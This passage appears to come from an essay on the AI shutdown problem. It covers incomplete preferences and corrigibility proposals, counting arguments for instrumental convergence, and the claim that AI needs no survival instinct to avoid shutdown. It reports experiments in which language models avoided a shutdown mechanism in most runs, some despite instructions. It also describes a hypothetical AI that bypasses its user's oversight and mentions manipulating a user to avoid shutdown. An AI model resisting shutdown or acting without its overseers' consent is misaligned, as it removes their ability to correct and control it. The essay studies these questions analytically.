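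That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but neutral agents may still be less useful to their users. Thornley argues that agents in the real world would not choose at random between long and short lives, because no action would make either length certain. But a neutral agent halfway through a valuable experiment would apparently not take a minute to prevent a power cut that would end the experiment. This follows partly from what the designers want, since an agent that would use resources to stay on when its goals are good would probably also do so when they are bad. The researchers plan to test how useful neutral agents are by the ordinary standard, but have not done so yet.

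The proposal also covers less than corrigibility does. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them. *Corrigibility* required that any new agents accept correction as well. Completeness therefore cannot be the only reason that Soares and colleagues failed to meet all their requirements.

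Other premises are also to blame. In 2024, Thornley proved that an agent will try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button whenever it prefers the outcome that would result. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. An agent might have complete preferences that include obeying requests, or it might take a request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful.

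These alternatives have their own difficulties. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) shows that an error in the AI's programmed assumptions about human values can remove its reason to obey. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. Manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resisting, for example, but doing good work to avoid it does not.

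*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over every other task, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying. This means giving up von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, since the agent would not accept even a tiny chance of disobeying in exchange for a better result. As with Russell's paradox, the contradiction shows that the assumptions are inconsistent, and people differ on which to give up.

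### Completeness outside the shutdown problem

Economists who used standard expected utility theory assumed completeness, and AI developers assume something similar when they train chatbots. They show people two answers and ask which is better, then train the chatbot to produce answers like the ones people chose. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this method does not let people say they cannot compare the answers. Someone who cannot compare a kind answer with a thorough one might pick the first today and the second tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices. In their model, this can also make the system less likely to defer to that person, unless it tracks its uncertainty about what the person wants.

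Completeness is persuasive because people must eventually choose, and their choice looks like a ranking. Examples about money make it more persuasive, since one sum is always larger than the other or the two are equal. For the same reason, the assumption causes little trouble when people trade a single good and more when they compare things like the egg and the album.

The economist Robert Aumann published the repair, a theory of utility without completeness, in 1962, before the AI argument appeared. Philosophers later argued that gaps in preferences are common in ordinary life. The coherence argument did not lead to that discovery, but its failure gave Thornley a reason to use incomplete preferences in designing AI. The case resembles Galileo's slope in this respect.

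Whether rationality requires complete preferences is still disputed, but Thornley needs only the weaker claim that a capable agent can have gaps in its preferences without wasting what it values. If that claim is right, designers who assumed completeness ruled out a large class of agents without good reason. This is the best evidence that an argument about AI risk exposed a confusion that mattered elsewhere, though it comes from the coherence argument, not instrumental convergence.

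### Counting goals and predicting training

The alleged mistake in the argument for instrumental convergence is about probability. Krakovna and Kramar counted the rewards that fit an agent's training, much as Turner and colleagues had counted arrangements of rewards in general. Suppose shutting down would be best in some new situation. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, staying on becomes best for a patient agent. With nine such states, at least nine arrangements favour staying on for every one that favours shutting down.

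Forecasting from this requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of these arrangements. Thorstad objects, as he did to Turner's theorem, that experience favours some values over others. For example, a decent person who has never seen an albino snake will still probably not steal one left unattended.

Machine learning could not work if the assumption were true in general. Suppose a system must label ten photographs as cats or dogs, and its training covers seven of them. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the other three, and all eight fit the training equally well. Each remaining photograph is a cat in four of the eight, so if all eight were equally likely, the system would do no better than chance. Trained systems usually do much better on new photographs, because training favours some ways of labelling them over others.

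People who train AI therefore had no reason to rely on the assumption, and their success is evidence against it. The mistake seems confined to arguments about AI risk, which makes it a slip. Giving every possibility the same weight is a strong claim about what training does, but it is tempting because it looks like a modest way to admit ignorance. Researchers could instead study which goals training tends to produce, which they would have had to do anyway to build reliable systems.

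The count still shows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad's example is reassuring only if the new situation resembles ones the agent has learned to handle. A request to shut down during a dangerous project may not resemble those, and he agrees that including more such requests in training could help.

### Avoiding shutdown without a survival instinct

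The arguments may also have exposed a mistake among some critics, who reply that AI has no reason to avoid shutdown because, unlike animals, it did not evolve a survival instinct. Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason without any such instinct, because it cannot finish its task after shutting down. The critics' inference is understandable, since the creatures we know best avoid death partly out of fear.

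An AI that has exactly the same goals as its user may still have a reason to avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves this for cases in which a person and an AI each lack some information. For example, suppose an AI knows that a software update is safe, but a misleading warning would lead its user to switch it off before it could install the update. If both want the update to succeed, the AI serves that goal better by installing it without asking. Giving one of them more information can make the problem worse.

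Experiments with language models provide some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%.

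Thorstad points out that the models had orders to finish the problems and no reason to think anything important depended on shutting down. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. These are good reasons not to infer that AI would resist shutdown to carry out a catastrophe. But if the models were only trying to finish their work, this supports the point about survival instincts, because an ordinary task was enough to produce the behaviour.

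The instrumental convergence argument deserves much of the credit for this correction. Years before researchers ran such tests, Omohundro and Bostrom explained why survival could be useful to a system that did not value it for its own sake. Critics can accept the correction and still reject the argument's conclusion that most AI would seek power.
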